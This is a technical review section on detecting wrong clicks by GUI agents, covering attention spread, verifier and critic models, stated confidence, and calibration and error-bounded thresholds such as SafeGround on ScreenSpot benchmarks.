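Kim and colleagues argue that training with boxes alone teaches a model where to attend but doesn't ensure that it attends there for the right reason. A model might learn to rely on a superficial cue that happens to mark the target in its training data. In an unfamiliar application, the same cue could draw concentrated attention to the wrong element.

The method adds three losses to training. The first penalizes a small language model's errors in reconstructing the instruction from the image patches, each weighted by the attention it got. The second penalizes differences between the attention maps that the reconstructed and original instructions produce. The third pushes the attention map's entropy towards 0.5, the entropy of a 0.8–0.2 split between two patches. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the method raised the 3-billion-parameter GUI-Actor's accuracy from 48.0%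 to 51.0% and GUI-AIMA's from 55.2% to 57.1%.

The reconstruction step might also be used to flag possible wrong clicks while the agent is running. If the attended patches don't contain enough information to reconstruct the instruction, the agent may be looking at the wrong element, even if its attention is concentrated. Kim and colleagues discard this component after training, so they haven't tested the idea. It could fail when two elements look alike, because the small model might reconstruct the same instruction from either one.

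They do report attention measurements on ScreenSpot-Pro, averaged over right and wrong clicks:

| Measure | Text, before | Text, after | Icons, before | Icons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention inside the target's box | 0.171 | 0.228 | 0.058 | 0.083 |
| Patch entropy (nats) | 4.15 | 3.40 | 4.33 | 3.55 |

Even before the added training, icons had only slightly higher entropy than text, although the agents missed them far more often. GUI-Actor, for example, hit 60.7% of text targets and 27.5% of icons. If entropy depended only on whether the click was right, a gap of 0.18 nats between icons and text would mean that wrong clicks averaged just 0.5 nats more than correct ones. The estimate is rough, partly because text targets are often wider, which raises the entropy of correct clicks and hides some of the difference between correct and wrong ones. But it suggests that raw patch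 entropy may be a weak signal for these agents.

The main worry about sharper maps is that they may no longer show when the model is uncertain. Kim and colleagues added the entropy loss because a map split across several similar buttons could satisfy the other two losses. A spread score is meant to detect such a split, but the entropy loss encourages the model to concentrate on one button, whether or not there is good reason to choose it.

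Entropy fell by about the same amount for icons (0.79) as for text (0.75), and the retrained GUI-Actor still missed 68% of icons, so the attention maps for its wrong clicks probably became sharper too. Spread would remain as useful if every map's entropy fell by the same amount, because the ranking of clicks would stay the same and only the threshold would have to change. It would become less useful if the maps for wrong clicks sharpened more than those for correct ones, but Kim and colleagues don't report the two separately. The same question is open for V2P, which also suppresses attention on the background.

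The entropy loss contributes little to overall accuracy. Without it, GUI-Actor scored 50.6% instead of 51.0%, a difference of about six clicks in 1,581. The loss raised accuracy on icons from 29.6% to 31.6% and slightly lowered it on text. A developer who wanted to keep spread as a warning could leave this loss out and give up little accuracy, although Kim and colleagues don't report how much of the sharpening comes from it.

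The closest evidence on how sharpening affects a warning comes from Tao and colleagues, who cropped the screenshot around the agent's first answer and asked again. This made the agents more accurate and their digits sharper. For UGround, the average PSS rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on correct clicks and from 0.25 to 0.46 on errors that weren't near misses, so the gap between them shrank from 0.27 to 0.20. For ShowUI, it shrank from 0.19 to 0.17. The gap between correct clicks and near misses widened for UGround, from 0.09 to 0.20, and narrowed slightly for ShowUI. This evidence is indirect because the study cropped screenshots instead of training the agents, and measured PSS instead of attention spread. The errors that remain after cropping may also be different ones. Whether training for sharper attention weakens the warning is untested.

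## A second model that checks the proposed click

The spread of attention can't flag a wrong click if its attention map looks like that of a correct click. A second model might, because it checks the proposed point against the screenshot. GUI-Actor's grounding verifier receives the instruction and the screenshot with the proposed point marked, but not the attention weights, so it can reject a point that has 0.99 of the attention.

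### How the verifier scores a point

With the verifier switched on, *GUI-Actor* chooses a click in four steps:

1. The attention map supplies the candidates, which are the centres of up to 20 patches and the weighted centres of regions. The weights are the verifier's scores for the individual patches.
2. The software marks each candidate with a hollow red circle and cuts out a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels around it.
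3. The verifier reads this crop and the instruction, and assigns probabilities to the answers "True" and "False". The candidate's score is s = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).
4. The agent goes through the candidates in order of attention and clicks the first one whose score is above a threshold. If none passes, it clicks the one with the highest score.

Attention therefore affects which points the verifier sees and in what order, but not their scores. The order can determine the click. With a threshold of 0.95, a first candidate that scores 0.96 is chosen even if the second would have scored 0.99.

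The verifier is a fine-tuned version of UI-TARS-2B-SFT, a small agent that writes click coordinates. The assumption behind the design is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Some evidence supports this, since the verifier improves clickers that are much more accurate than a UI-TARS model of its size, which hits only 27.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro.

On a 3840 by 2160 screen, the crop shows 12% of the pixels. If two windows each have an "Apply" button, a crop may show the verifier only one of them, and either could seem to fit the instruction. Averaging the scores from two larger crops, 1,200 and 1,400 pixels wide, raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 44.2% to 44.5%, or about five more correct clicks.

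### What the training examples teach

The training set has 730,000 examples from phones, desktops and the web, half positive and half negative. A positive example has the circle at the centre of the target's box. A negative example has it either at the centre of another element on the same screen or at a random point outside the target's box.

The wrong-element negatives are relevant to competition between targets, because some of them mark a neighbouring icon or a lookalike. Random points are mostly easy to reject because few land near the target. For a button of 100 by 40 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 20-pixel band around it covers 7,200 pixels, so only about 1 in 290 random points outside the button would land there.

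The positive examples are always at the centre of an element, and the negative ones are rarely just outside it, so the verifier gets little training on where the boundary lies. It could learn to accept any circle that overlaps the right element.

This matters for small icons that straddle patches. If a 20-pixel icon is centred on the corner where four 28-pixel patches meet, all four patch centres miss it by 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, while the centre of the merged region hits it. If the verifier scores one of the patch centres above the threshold, the agent can click there and miss the icon. *GUI-Actor* doesn't report how often the verifier accepts near misses.

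### Gains, losses and cost

The verifier raised overall accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro for every version of the agent, including the two frozen versions, in which training changed only the added action head and special tokens.

| Agent | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.7% | 41.8% |
| 7B | 40.7% | 44.2% |
| 3B, Qwen2.5-VL | 42.2% | 45.9% |
| 7B, Qwen2.5-VL | 44.6% | 47.7% |
| 2B, frozen | 25.4% | 34.0% |
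| 7B, frozen | 22.9% | 35.8% |

The frozen 7B agent gained 12.9 points. The verifier can only pick from the candidates it gets, so on at least 12.9% of screens the agent's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right. The fully trained 7B agent gained 3.5 points, or about 55 clicks in 1,581, and on the easier ScreenSpot-v2 it gained only 1.4 points (from 89.5% to 90.9%). Some of these gains may come from the added region centres rather than from the verifier recognising errors.

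Each gain is also a net figure, so a verifier that corrected 80 clicks and made 25 correct ones wrong would raise accuracy as much as one that corrected 55 and made none wrong. Only the net figure matters when the verifier is used to choose a click, but when it is used to decide whether to withhold one, the number of clicks it made wrong also matters, because it shows how often the verifier picks a wrong point over a right one.

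Most of the 7B agent's improvement was on text, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.7%. Accuracy on icons rose only from 16.4% to 17.6%, although there were far more errors to correct. Either the right icon was rarely among the candidates or the verifier couldn't recognise it.

Accuracy fell in some categories. With the Qwen2.5-VL backbone, the 7B agent's score on scientific software dropped from 50.8% to 47.2%, while its score on computer-aided design rose from 38.3% to 48.3%. The drop may partly be noise, because *GUI-Actor* reports two sets of category results for the original 7B agent with the verifier, and although both average 44.2%, scientific software is 44.5% in one and 47.2% in the other.

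*GUI-Actor* also compares its compute use with that of Aguvis, an agent that writes coordinates. To get alternatives for the verifier, Aguvis made one greedy prediction and 20 random ones, 21 runs in all, while GUI-Actor got its candidates from a single run. *GUI-Actor* reports using about 5% as much compute as Aguvis, but that figure is 1/21 and leaves out the verifier. If a check by the 2B model takes two-sevenths of the compute of a 7B run, Aguvis needs the equivalent of 27 runs to propose and check 21 points. GUI-Actor needs 1.3 if the first candidate passes and 6.7 if it checks 20, so it uses between 5% and 25% as much compute as Aguvis. GUI-Actor was also more accurate on all three benchmarks, which is unsurprising because Aguvis's samples were mostly near-identical and gave the verifier little to choose from.

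### Choosing a click and withholding one

All these results concern choosing among candidates. *GUI-Actor* never uses the verifier to withhold a click, and it reports neither an AUROC nor the calibration of the verifier's score.

A verifier can be good at choosing the best click on a screen but bad at deciding when to withhold a click. Choosing only requires it to rank the points on one screen, while withholding requires it to score correct clicks on some screens higher than wrong clicks on others. Suppose that on one screen the right button scores 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. On another screen the target is missing, and the two candidates score 0.9 and 0.8. The verifier has made the best possible choice on both screens, but any threshold that accepts the correct click at 0.6 also accepts the wrong one at 0.9.

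The verifier can also detect an error without being able to prevent it. In the earlier map, 0.99 of the attention is on the wrong icon and 0.01 is on the patch beside it. The second patch falls below the cut-off, so the wrong icon is the only candidate, and the agent clicks it even if the verifier gives it a score of 0.05. A spread score misses wrong clicks like this one, where attention is concentrated, so the accuracy figures may not reflect much of the verifier's value as a safeguard.

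A score of 0.96 is also weaker evidence that a point is correct if it was found after 19 rejections than if it was the only point checked. If each wrong point independently has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring points tend to get similar scores.

The thresholds are 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on the two easier benchmarks. The stated reason is that a lower threshold relies more on the clicker, which suits screens where the clicker is usually right. This could be the wrong adjustment if the goal is to withhold wrong clicks, because a lower threshold also lets more of them through.

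### A model that judges its own click

A cheaper option is to ask the agent whether its own click was right. Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on ScreenSpot-Pro. P(True) asks the model to choose between two answers, A for correct and B for wrong, and uses the probability of A as the score. The second method asks for a confidence rating from 1 to 10, and the third has the model criticise its answer before it states its confidence. These are the AUROC results:

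| Method | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Self-critique, then confidence | 0.547 | 0.513 | 0.404 |

The ratings were worse than chance for all three agents. P(True) was useful for two of them but slightly misleading for EvoCUA. For MAI-UI, it came close to PACE, the weighted digit entropy, which reached 0.790. In the two Stata examples from earlier, EvoCUA gave both the correct and the wrong click a P(True) of 0.98, although their digit entropies were very different. So the model's digit probabilities can contain information about an error that its answer to a direct question doesn't.

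Training a model for GUI tasks may weaken its ability to judge proposed actions. *OS-Oracle*, discussed below, reports that ScaleCUA-7B, an agent trained to operate software, judged actions correctly 45.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Critics that judge the whole action

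GUI-Actor's verifier checks whether a point fits an instruction, while a pre-click critic checks more broadly whether a proposed action would advance the user's task. The critic's input is usually the task, the earlier actions and the current screenshot, so it could catch an accurately placed click on "Save" when the task requires "Save as".

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model, GUI-Critic-R1, on about 6,000 examples from phones. The wrong actions in these examples came from real agents, and GPT-4o filtered out doubtful labels. The critic describes the screen, predicts the result of the proposed action, gives a verdict and suggests a correction. It raised an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, from 22.4% to 27.6%.

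Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, tested this critic and others on 738 actions that people had labelled as correct or wrong. The actions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on phones, desktops and websites, and included typing and scrolling as well as clicks. GUI-Critic-R1 was right 59.5% of the time. OS-Oracle-7B, which Wu and colleagues trained on 310,000 examples, was right 68.0% of the time, and GPT-5 68.2%.

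A critic's accuracy and published F1 score together give an estimate of how many wrong actions it stops. If a critic approves T correct actions and makes E mistakes in total, then F1 = 2T / (2T + E). For OS-Oracle-7B, the accuracy gives E = 236, and an F1 of 0.728 then gives T = 316. The other 186 actions it judged correctly must be wrong actions that it rejected.

The same calculation for the other critics limits how many of the 738 actions can have been correct. No critic can approve more correct actions than there are, or reject more wrong ones. The number of correct actions must therefore be between 341 and 415, which gives these ranges:

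| Critic | Accuracy | Wrong actions rejected | Correct actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 32–40% | 73–89% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 28–34% | 79–96% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 47–58% | 76–93% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 64–79% | 60–73% |

The estimates assume that F1 treats "correct" as the positive class. On that assumption, GUI-Critic-R1 let about two-thirds of the wrong actions through. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than a critic could get by always giving the same answer, which is at most 56%. OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 blocked more actions, both wrong and correct. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so critics today could score higher.

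Other results look better but come from easier or less informative tests. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a critic of this kind agreed with human judges on 88.7% of 200 sampled steps. Whether that is a good score depends on how many of the steps were correct. If 85% were correct, a critic that approved every step would have agreed with the judges 85% of the time.

In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) object to random negatives like GUI-Actor's because they don't resemble the errors agents really make. They collected right and wrong actions from two versions of UI-TARS on Android tasks and trained a critic to answer "correct" or "wrong" with no explanation. It was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a critic that reasoned first. But the reasoning critic had far less training data, and the test actions came from the same two datasets as the training actions.

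GAIA's labels also train the critic to accept near misses, because they count a click as correct if it is within 14% of the screen distance from the reference point. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels horizontally, and many wrong buttons are closer to the reference point than that.

The GAIA critic's benefit on ScreenSpot-v2 depended on which model proposed the clicks. When the critic chose among eight proposals, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 65.0% to 70.4%, but UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 90.8% to 90.2%. A second round of training brought UI-TARS-1.5 to 91.0%, barely above its score without the critic. GUI-Actor's verifier also helped weak models most. Checking a single proposed action with the critic adds 0.47 seconds to the agent's 1.01, so the delay would be modest even if it ran on every step.

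*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on near misses, because some of its negative examples are clicks on the empty space beside the right element. The paper's critic, HiViG, also receives a red X marking the proposed point. When the critic was trained without the mark, an agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%, which suggests that critics have difficulty matching written coordinates to the screen. These rates are for whole tasks, so they don't show how many wrong clicks the critic stopped.

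A poor critic can make an agent worse. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GUI-Critic-R1 lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate from 41.4% to 36.1%, perhaps because it had learned from the errors of weaker agents and rejected good actions from a stronger one.

### When the clicker and the checker fail together

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the clicker. For example, a clicker might get 80 of 100 clicks right, and a checker might approve 90% of the correct clicks and 20% of the wrong ones. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the checker approves 72 correct clicks and 4 wrong ones, so 95% of approved clicks are correct, compared with 80% of all clicks. If half of the wrong clicks instead come from a mistake that both models make, the checker approves all 10 of those and 2 of the other 10 wrong clicks, and only 86% of approved clicks are correct.

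A test on random wrong points would miss this problem because it would measure how often the checker accepts wrong points in general. An agent's safety depends on how often the checker accepts the wrong points this clicker proposes.

GUI-Actor's original clicker uses Qwen2-VL, and its verifier is built on UI-TARS, which comes from the same model family. Both also learned from AMEX, a collection of Android screens that supplies 155,000 of the verifier's 730,000 examples. If AMEX labels the wrong icon as "settings", both models may learn the same mistake. This shared data probably matters little on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has only desktop software, but it could matter on phones.

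The small gain on icons is consistent with the two models sharing weaknesses. The 7B clicker hit 16.4% of icons, and a UI-TARS model of the verifier's size hit 8.4%. If neither model can recognize an obscure symbol in a professional program, the verifier can't correct the clicker. But two unrelated models could also have the same weakness if such symbols are rare in training data generally.

Little evidence suggests that a shared backbone is the main problem. GUI-Actor's verifier added 3.5 points to the 7B agent built on Qwen2-VL and 3.1 points to the one built on Qwen2.5-VL, so it helped no more when the agent used the newer backbone. However, the two backbones are closely related.

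GAIA provides a broader comparison, because its critic is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but learned from the errors of UI-TARS. On Android tasks where the agent has to plan each step, the critic raised the success rates of the two UI-TARS versions by 9.3 and 8.7 points, that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.8, and that of Doubao, a commercial agent, by 2.0. A critic that misses the same errors as its backbone could explain the small gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but not the even smaller one for Doubao. Learning from a particular agent's errors therefore seems to matter more than having a different backbone. The gains also depend on how varied each agent's proposals are, so they don't measure shared errors directly.

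The agent's description of its action can also mislead a critic. Many agents describe an action before they give its coordinates, for example "double-click the SpecialProjects folder". Lee and colleagues found that critics tend to approve such an action because the description is sensible, even when the coordinates point elsewhere. They therefore hid the description in 30% of the training examples. Without this step, the success rate on a set of phone tasks fell from 51.5% to 47.1%. GUI-Actor's verifier avoids the problem because it receives only the instruction and the marked point, not the agent's description.

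### Combining spread with a verifier's score

A verifier's score rates the chosen click, and attention spread could complement it by adding information about the clicking model's alternatives. No published study appears to have tested the two together. GUI-Actor could provide both measurements for the same clicks if researchers turned off early stopping so that the verifier scored every candidate.

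The test would have to specify which click it evaluates. If the verifier chooses the click, the attention map shows how the candidates compared before that choice. Attention split between two buttons is a reason to doubt the click when the agent follows attention alone, but a weaker one if the verifier has scored one button 0.98 and the other 0.03. The simplest test would evaluate the candidate that received the most attention and use the verifier only to score it.

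The combination could then be a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that the click is correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × spread + b₂ × log(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the verifier's score, and the researcher fits the three b values to labelled clicks. Spread is worth including only if the combined score has a clearly higher AUROC than the verifier alone on clicks not used in the fitting. Outperforming spread alone would not be enough, since the verifier's score might account for all of the improvement.

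The overall AUROC could still hide whether the verifier catches the most important errors, which are the wrong clicks that attention spread misses. Suppose 20 of 100 clicks are wrong, 10 with spread-out attention and 10 with concentrated attention, and a spread threshold stops the first 10. If the verifier rejects 6 of the other 10, the two checks together stop 16 wrong clicks. If it accepts all 10, the two checks stop only the 10 that the threshold stops alone, even if the verifier would have rejected those too. A useful study would therefore report the verifier's AUROC separately for clicks with concentrated attention.

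It would also report near misses separately, since neither signal seems well suited to catching them. Pairing negatives just outside the target's edge with positives just inside it would address this weakness more directly.

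## From score to threshold, and whether the threshold holds on other applications

Before an agent can use a spread measure, a digit entropy or a verifier's score, someone must decide which values are good enough for it to click. A developer can convert the score into an estimated probability that the click is correct and have the agent click only when that probability is above, say, 95%. Or the developer can set a cut-off on the score itself that lets few enough wrong clicks through. Both methods need a calibration set, a collection of clicks already labelled as right or wrong, and both assume later clicks resemble the labelled ones.

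### Fitting a probability

Temperature scaling suits scores that already look like probabilities, such as the average token probability c. Its simplest form divides the log-odds of c by a number T to get the estimated probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (1/T) × log(c / (1 − c))

The developer picks the T that makes the calibration labels most probable. A T above 1 moves every estimate towards 0.5. For example, T = 2 turns 0.939 into 0.80.

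Changing T can't move an estimate from one side of 0.5 to the other, and some GUI agents' estimates need that correction. Li and colleagues report that EvoCUA-8B has an average token confidence of 0.833 on ScreenSpot-Pro but is right only 35.2% of the time. Adding a constant to the right-hand side of the equation makes the correction possible. The result is a logistic regression with one input, which also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropy.

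Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It sorts the clicks by score and starts with 1 for each correct click and 0 for each wrong one. Wherever a higher score has a lower value, it replaces the values with their average, and it repeats this until they never fall. Applied to score A from the ten invented clicks in the first section, it gives:

| Score A | Results | Fitted probability |
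|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.25 | both wrong | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | one of two correct | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | two of three correct | 0.67 |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | all correct | 1 |

The last row shows the danger of a small calibration set. Three correct clicks give a fitted probability of 1, but an agent that is wrong 63% of the time would still get three clicks in a row right about 5% of the time.

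Neither method improves the ranking. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the clicks, and isotonic regression can only change it by giving clicks with neighbouring scores the same probability. A wrong click with very concentrated attention therefore still gets one of the highest probabilities after fitting. Fitting can lower that probability only by lowering it for the other top-ranked clicks too.

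### A cut-off that bounds the error rate

SafeGround, which Wang and colleagues built on sampled-click dispersion, takes the second route. The developer sets α, the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those the agent carries out. SafeGround then looks for the loosest cut-off on the dispersion score that keeps this share below α with high confidence.

Suppose a cut-off accepts n of the calibration clicks and X of those are wrong. The observed error rate X/n could be low by luck, so SafeGround replaces it with an upper limit U from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for proportions. If the true error rate among accepted clicks is R, the number of errors in n independent clicks follows a binomial distribution. U is the largest R at which X or fewer errors would still happen with a probability of at least δ. It solves

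Σₖ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ, with k running from 0 to X

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clicks from n. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.05. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, U is about 0.28, so the data support a limit of 28% but not one of 25%.

The limit is reliable because R can exceed U only when the agent makes unusually few errors on the calibration clicks, so few that the probability of a result this good was below δ. For a cut-off fixed in advance, this happens with at most 5% of calibration sets.

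SafeGround can meet only loose error limits on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wang and colleagues used it with a stronger backup model at permitted error rates from 34% to 50%. GTA1-7B has no valid cut-off at 34%, 38% or 42%, and the lowest tested rate it can meet is 46%. Since GTA1 is wrong on 53% of the test tasks when it makes every click itself, the score lowers the error rate on accepted clicks only slightly. Token probability did worse than dispersion at strict settings and often yielded no valid cut-off at 38%.

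The agent's most confident clicks must contain too many errors for 34% to be within reach. A shortage of labelled clicks doesn't explain it, because eight accepted clicks without an error would be enough. Ties may make the problem worse for GTA1, because no cut-off can separate right clicks from wrong ones when their screens have the same score.

When no cut-off passes, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable, so the developer finds out before deployment. A fitted probability would still produce a number for every click.

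### Testing every cut-off on the same clicks

The 5% failure rate applies to a single cut-off chosen before looking at the calibration results. SafeGround's published algorithm tries the score of every calibration click as a cut-off and keeps the loosest one that passes. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

Suppose a score is useless and the true error rate is slightly above the permitted 34% at every cut-off, so no cut-off should pass. The scan adds calibration clicks one at a time, from the most to the least confident. It finds a passing cut-off if the first 8 clicks contain no errors, the first 12 at most one, the first 17 at most two, or the first 21 at most three. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 9%, already above the promised 5%, and with 316 calibration clicks there are many more chances for a cut-off to pass wrongly after the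 21st.

Wang and colleagues present SafeGround as an extension of Learn Then Test, a general method for choosing settings through a series of hypothesis tests on held-out data. For each cut-off, the hypothesis is that the error rate is too high, and the developer may use the cut-off only after rejecting that hypothesis. Statisticians normally correct for multiple tests when any one false rejection would cause harm. The SafeGround algorithm shows no such correction, and the proof covers only a single fixed cut-off.

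A developer could close this gap in several ways:

- The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs. It is simple but expensive. With 316 cut-offs, certifying a 5% error rate takes 171 accepted clicks without an error instead of 59. With ten cut-offs chosen in advance, it takes 104.
- Fixed-sequence testing tries the cut-offs in a preset order, from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. It needs no smaller δ, but the first cut-off has to accept enough clicks to be able to pass.
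- Splitting the data uses one half of the calibration set to choose a cut-off and the other half to test it once.

The missing correction may do little harm in practice. With a useful score, stricter cut-offs have lower error rates than looser ones, so a cut-off that passes calibration by luck will probably exceed the error limit only slightly. Across 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test tasks, the average error rate on accepted test clicks stayed below the limit for every agent. However, the guarantee is about how many splits exceed the limit, which an average and a standard deviation don't show, so reporting that count would be a more direct test.

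### How many labelled clicks a strict limit needs

An error rate of 34% is far too high for sending payments or deleting files. Stricter limits need more data, even if the score is excellent. When none of the n accepted clicks is wrong, the equation for U becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 59. For 1%, it must be at least 299. Every error raises the requirement:

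| Wrong clicks among those accepted | Accepted clicks needed for 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

These are minimums, and an agent that should pass will often fail with so few clicks. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making no errors in 59 accepted clicks. If the test uses 208 accepted clicks and allows up to five errors, the same agent passes 76% of the time.

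The counts include only accepted clicks. If the cut-off accepts a quarter of the agent's clicks, getting 59 accepted clicks takes about 236 labelled ones. SafeGround's calibration set on ScreenSpot-Pro has about 316 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark. A quarter of these would give about 79 accepted clicks, and SafeGround could certify a 5% error rate only if none of them were wrong.

PACE's results show how hard that is. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the most confident clicks of several agents, again on ScreenSpot-Pro. For EvoCUA-8B, the top 10% were right 97.7% of the time and the top 20% were right 93.2% of the time. In a calibration set of 316 clicks from this agent, the top 10% would be too few to certify a 5% error rate, and the top 20% would contain too many errors. For MAI-UI-8B, even the top 5% had an error rate of 10%, and for UI-TARS-7B-SFT it was 54%. Labelling more clicks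 would not help with these two agents, because their most confident clicks are wrong too often.

Certifying a cut-off for one application is harder still. ScreenSpot-Pro spreads its 1,581 tasks over 23 applications, or about 69 each. An agent that gets half of them right makes about 34 correct clicks per application. Even if the score were perfect, accepting all 34 and nothing else, the certified error rate could be no lower than 8.4%. Certifying an error rate of 5% separately for each of the 23 applications would require at least 1,357 accepted clicks in total, with no errors.

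Collecting clicks from real use would help, but they may provide less evidence than the binomial calculation implies, because it assumes that clicks are independent. If an agent presses the same "Save" button 59 times in one session, this shows that it can find that button, but doesn't show that its error rate across the application is below 5%.

### Training the model to state its confidence

A different approach is to train the agent to report well-calibrated confidence. *HyperClick* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first asked existing models how confident they were in their clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. Their answers were nearly useless for predicting whether a click was correct. When UI-TARS-7B stated a confidence of at least 0.95, it was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% over all its clicks. GPT-4o was right about 1% of the time at that level. MiMo-VL-7B was less accurate when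 it was most confident (30.0%) than it was overall (38.3%).

HyperClick adds a confidence statement to the model's answer and trains both by reinforcement learning. The model gets one reward for clicking inside the target's box and another for its stated confidence ĉ:

reward = 1 − (ĉ − C)²

If C were 1 for every correct click and 0 for every wrong one, a model would get the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being correct. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and only 0.60 if it reports 1.

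HyperClick's C is 0 for wrong clicks. For correct ones, it is 1 at the centre of the box and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the box's width and height, falling to 0.14 at the middle of an edge and 0.02 at a corner. The model should therefore output a low confidence for a click that is certain to hit the box but likely to land near its edge. Because this confidence combines the chance of a hit with how central the hit will be, it needs a further fit before anyone can read it as a probability.

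Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with the simple 1-or-0 target. It got 47.7% of clicks right on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 48.2% for the version with the bell-curve target, a difference of about eight clicks. A developer who wants a probability would lose little accuracy by using the simple target.

The training makes stated confidence much more informative. These are the shares of correct clicks among those at or above each level of stated confidence on ScreenSpot-Pro:

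| Model | All clicks | At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 78.7% |

Some overconfidence remains. More than a fifth of the clicks that HyperClick-7B rated at 0.95 or above were wrong, although its training target should, if anything, make it underconfident.

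Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from a difference between the training and test screens. HyperClick learned to estimate its confidence mostly on public collections of phone, web and desktop screens, whereas ScreenSpot-Pro consists of professional software. If the model learned to be highly confident about clearly labelled buttons, it might remain so on screens where similar-looking controls are smaller and more numerous. Zhang and colleagues don't separate this explanation from a general failure to learn calibration.

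Stated confidence also varies between samples. When the model rated the same click eight times at a temperature of 1, the ratings had a variance of about 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 0.14). An agent that samples its ratings could therefore accept a click on one run and withhold the same click on another. Setting the temperature to 0, as in the accuracy tests, avoids this.

### From one benchmark to another

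A developer who calibrates on easy screens and deploys on hard ones can overestimate accuracy. As the first section showed, MAI-UI-8B's token confidence is almost the same on ScreenSpot-v2 as on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, although its accuracy falls from 94.5% to 49.4%. Fitting a probability to that confidence on ScreenSpot-v2 would barely change the values, because they already match the model's accuracy there on average. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the fitted probability would predict an accuracy of roughly 94%, almost twice the true figure.

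No single conversion from confidence to probability works for EvoCUA-8B on both benchmarks. On ScreenSpot-v2, its confidence of 0.875 is slightly below its accuracy of 91.0%, so a conversion fitted to that benchmark would raise it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its confidence is 48 points too high, so a fitted conversion would lower it.

These are averages over every token the model writes, and Li and colleagues argue that this averaging hides the uncertainty in the coordinates. A score computed only from the coordinate digits may track difficulty better, but how well it ranks clicks can also change from one benchmark to another. PACE's AUROC for MAI-UI, for example, drops to 0.596 on ScreenSpot-v2. Refitting the probabilities on ScreenSpot-v2 would correct their average but leave them barely able to separate right clicks from wrong ones. Li and colleagues present PACE as a way to rank clicks, not as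 a probability, and recommend separate calibration for applications that need probabilities.

A rule that withholds a fixed share of clicks avoids labels altogether, but it controls coverage instead of errors. With PACE, withholding the least confident 30% of EvoCUA's clicks stops 56.1% of the wrong ones on ScreenSpot-Pro and 72.2% on ScreenSpot-v2. The errors that remain differ far more than these figures suggest. On ScreenSpot-v2, where about 9% of all clicks are wrong, the accepted clicks would have an error rate of about 4%. On ScreenSpot-Pro it would be about 28%. (About 44% of the clicks in that analysis were wrong. This follows from two reported results for withholding half of the clicks: 78.6% of the wrong ones were stopped, and 81.0% of the accepted ones were right.)

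Even a score that ranks clicks equally well everywhere can break an error limit when the agent's accuracy changes. Let a be the agent's accuracy, t the share of correct clicks that the cut-off accepts, and f the share of wrong clicks that it accepts. The error rate among accepted clicks is

(1 − a)f / (at + (1 − a)f)

Accuracy can vary this much within a single benchmark. On UI-Vision, a set of desktop tasks, HyperClick-7B is right 50.0% of the time in entertainment software and 18.3% in creative software. If a cut-off accepted 60% of correct clicks and 5% of wrong ones in both, 7.7% of accepted clicks would be wrong in entertainment software and 27% in creative software.

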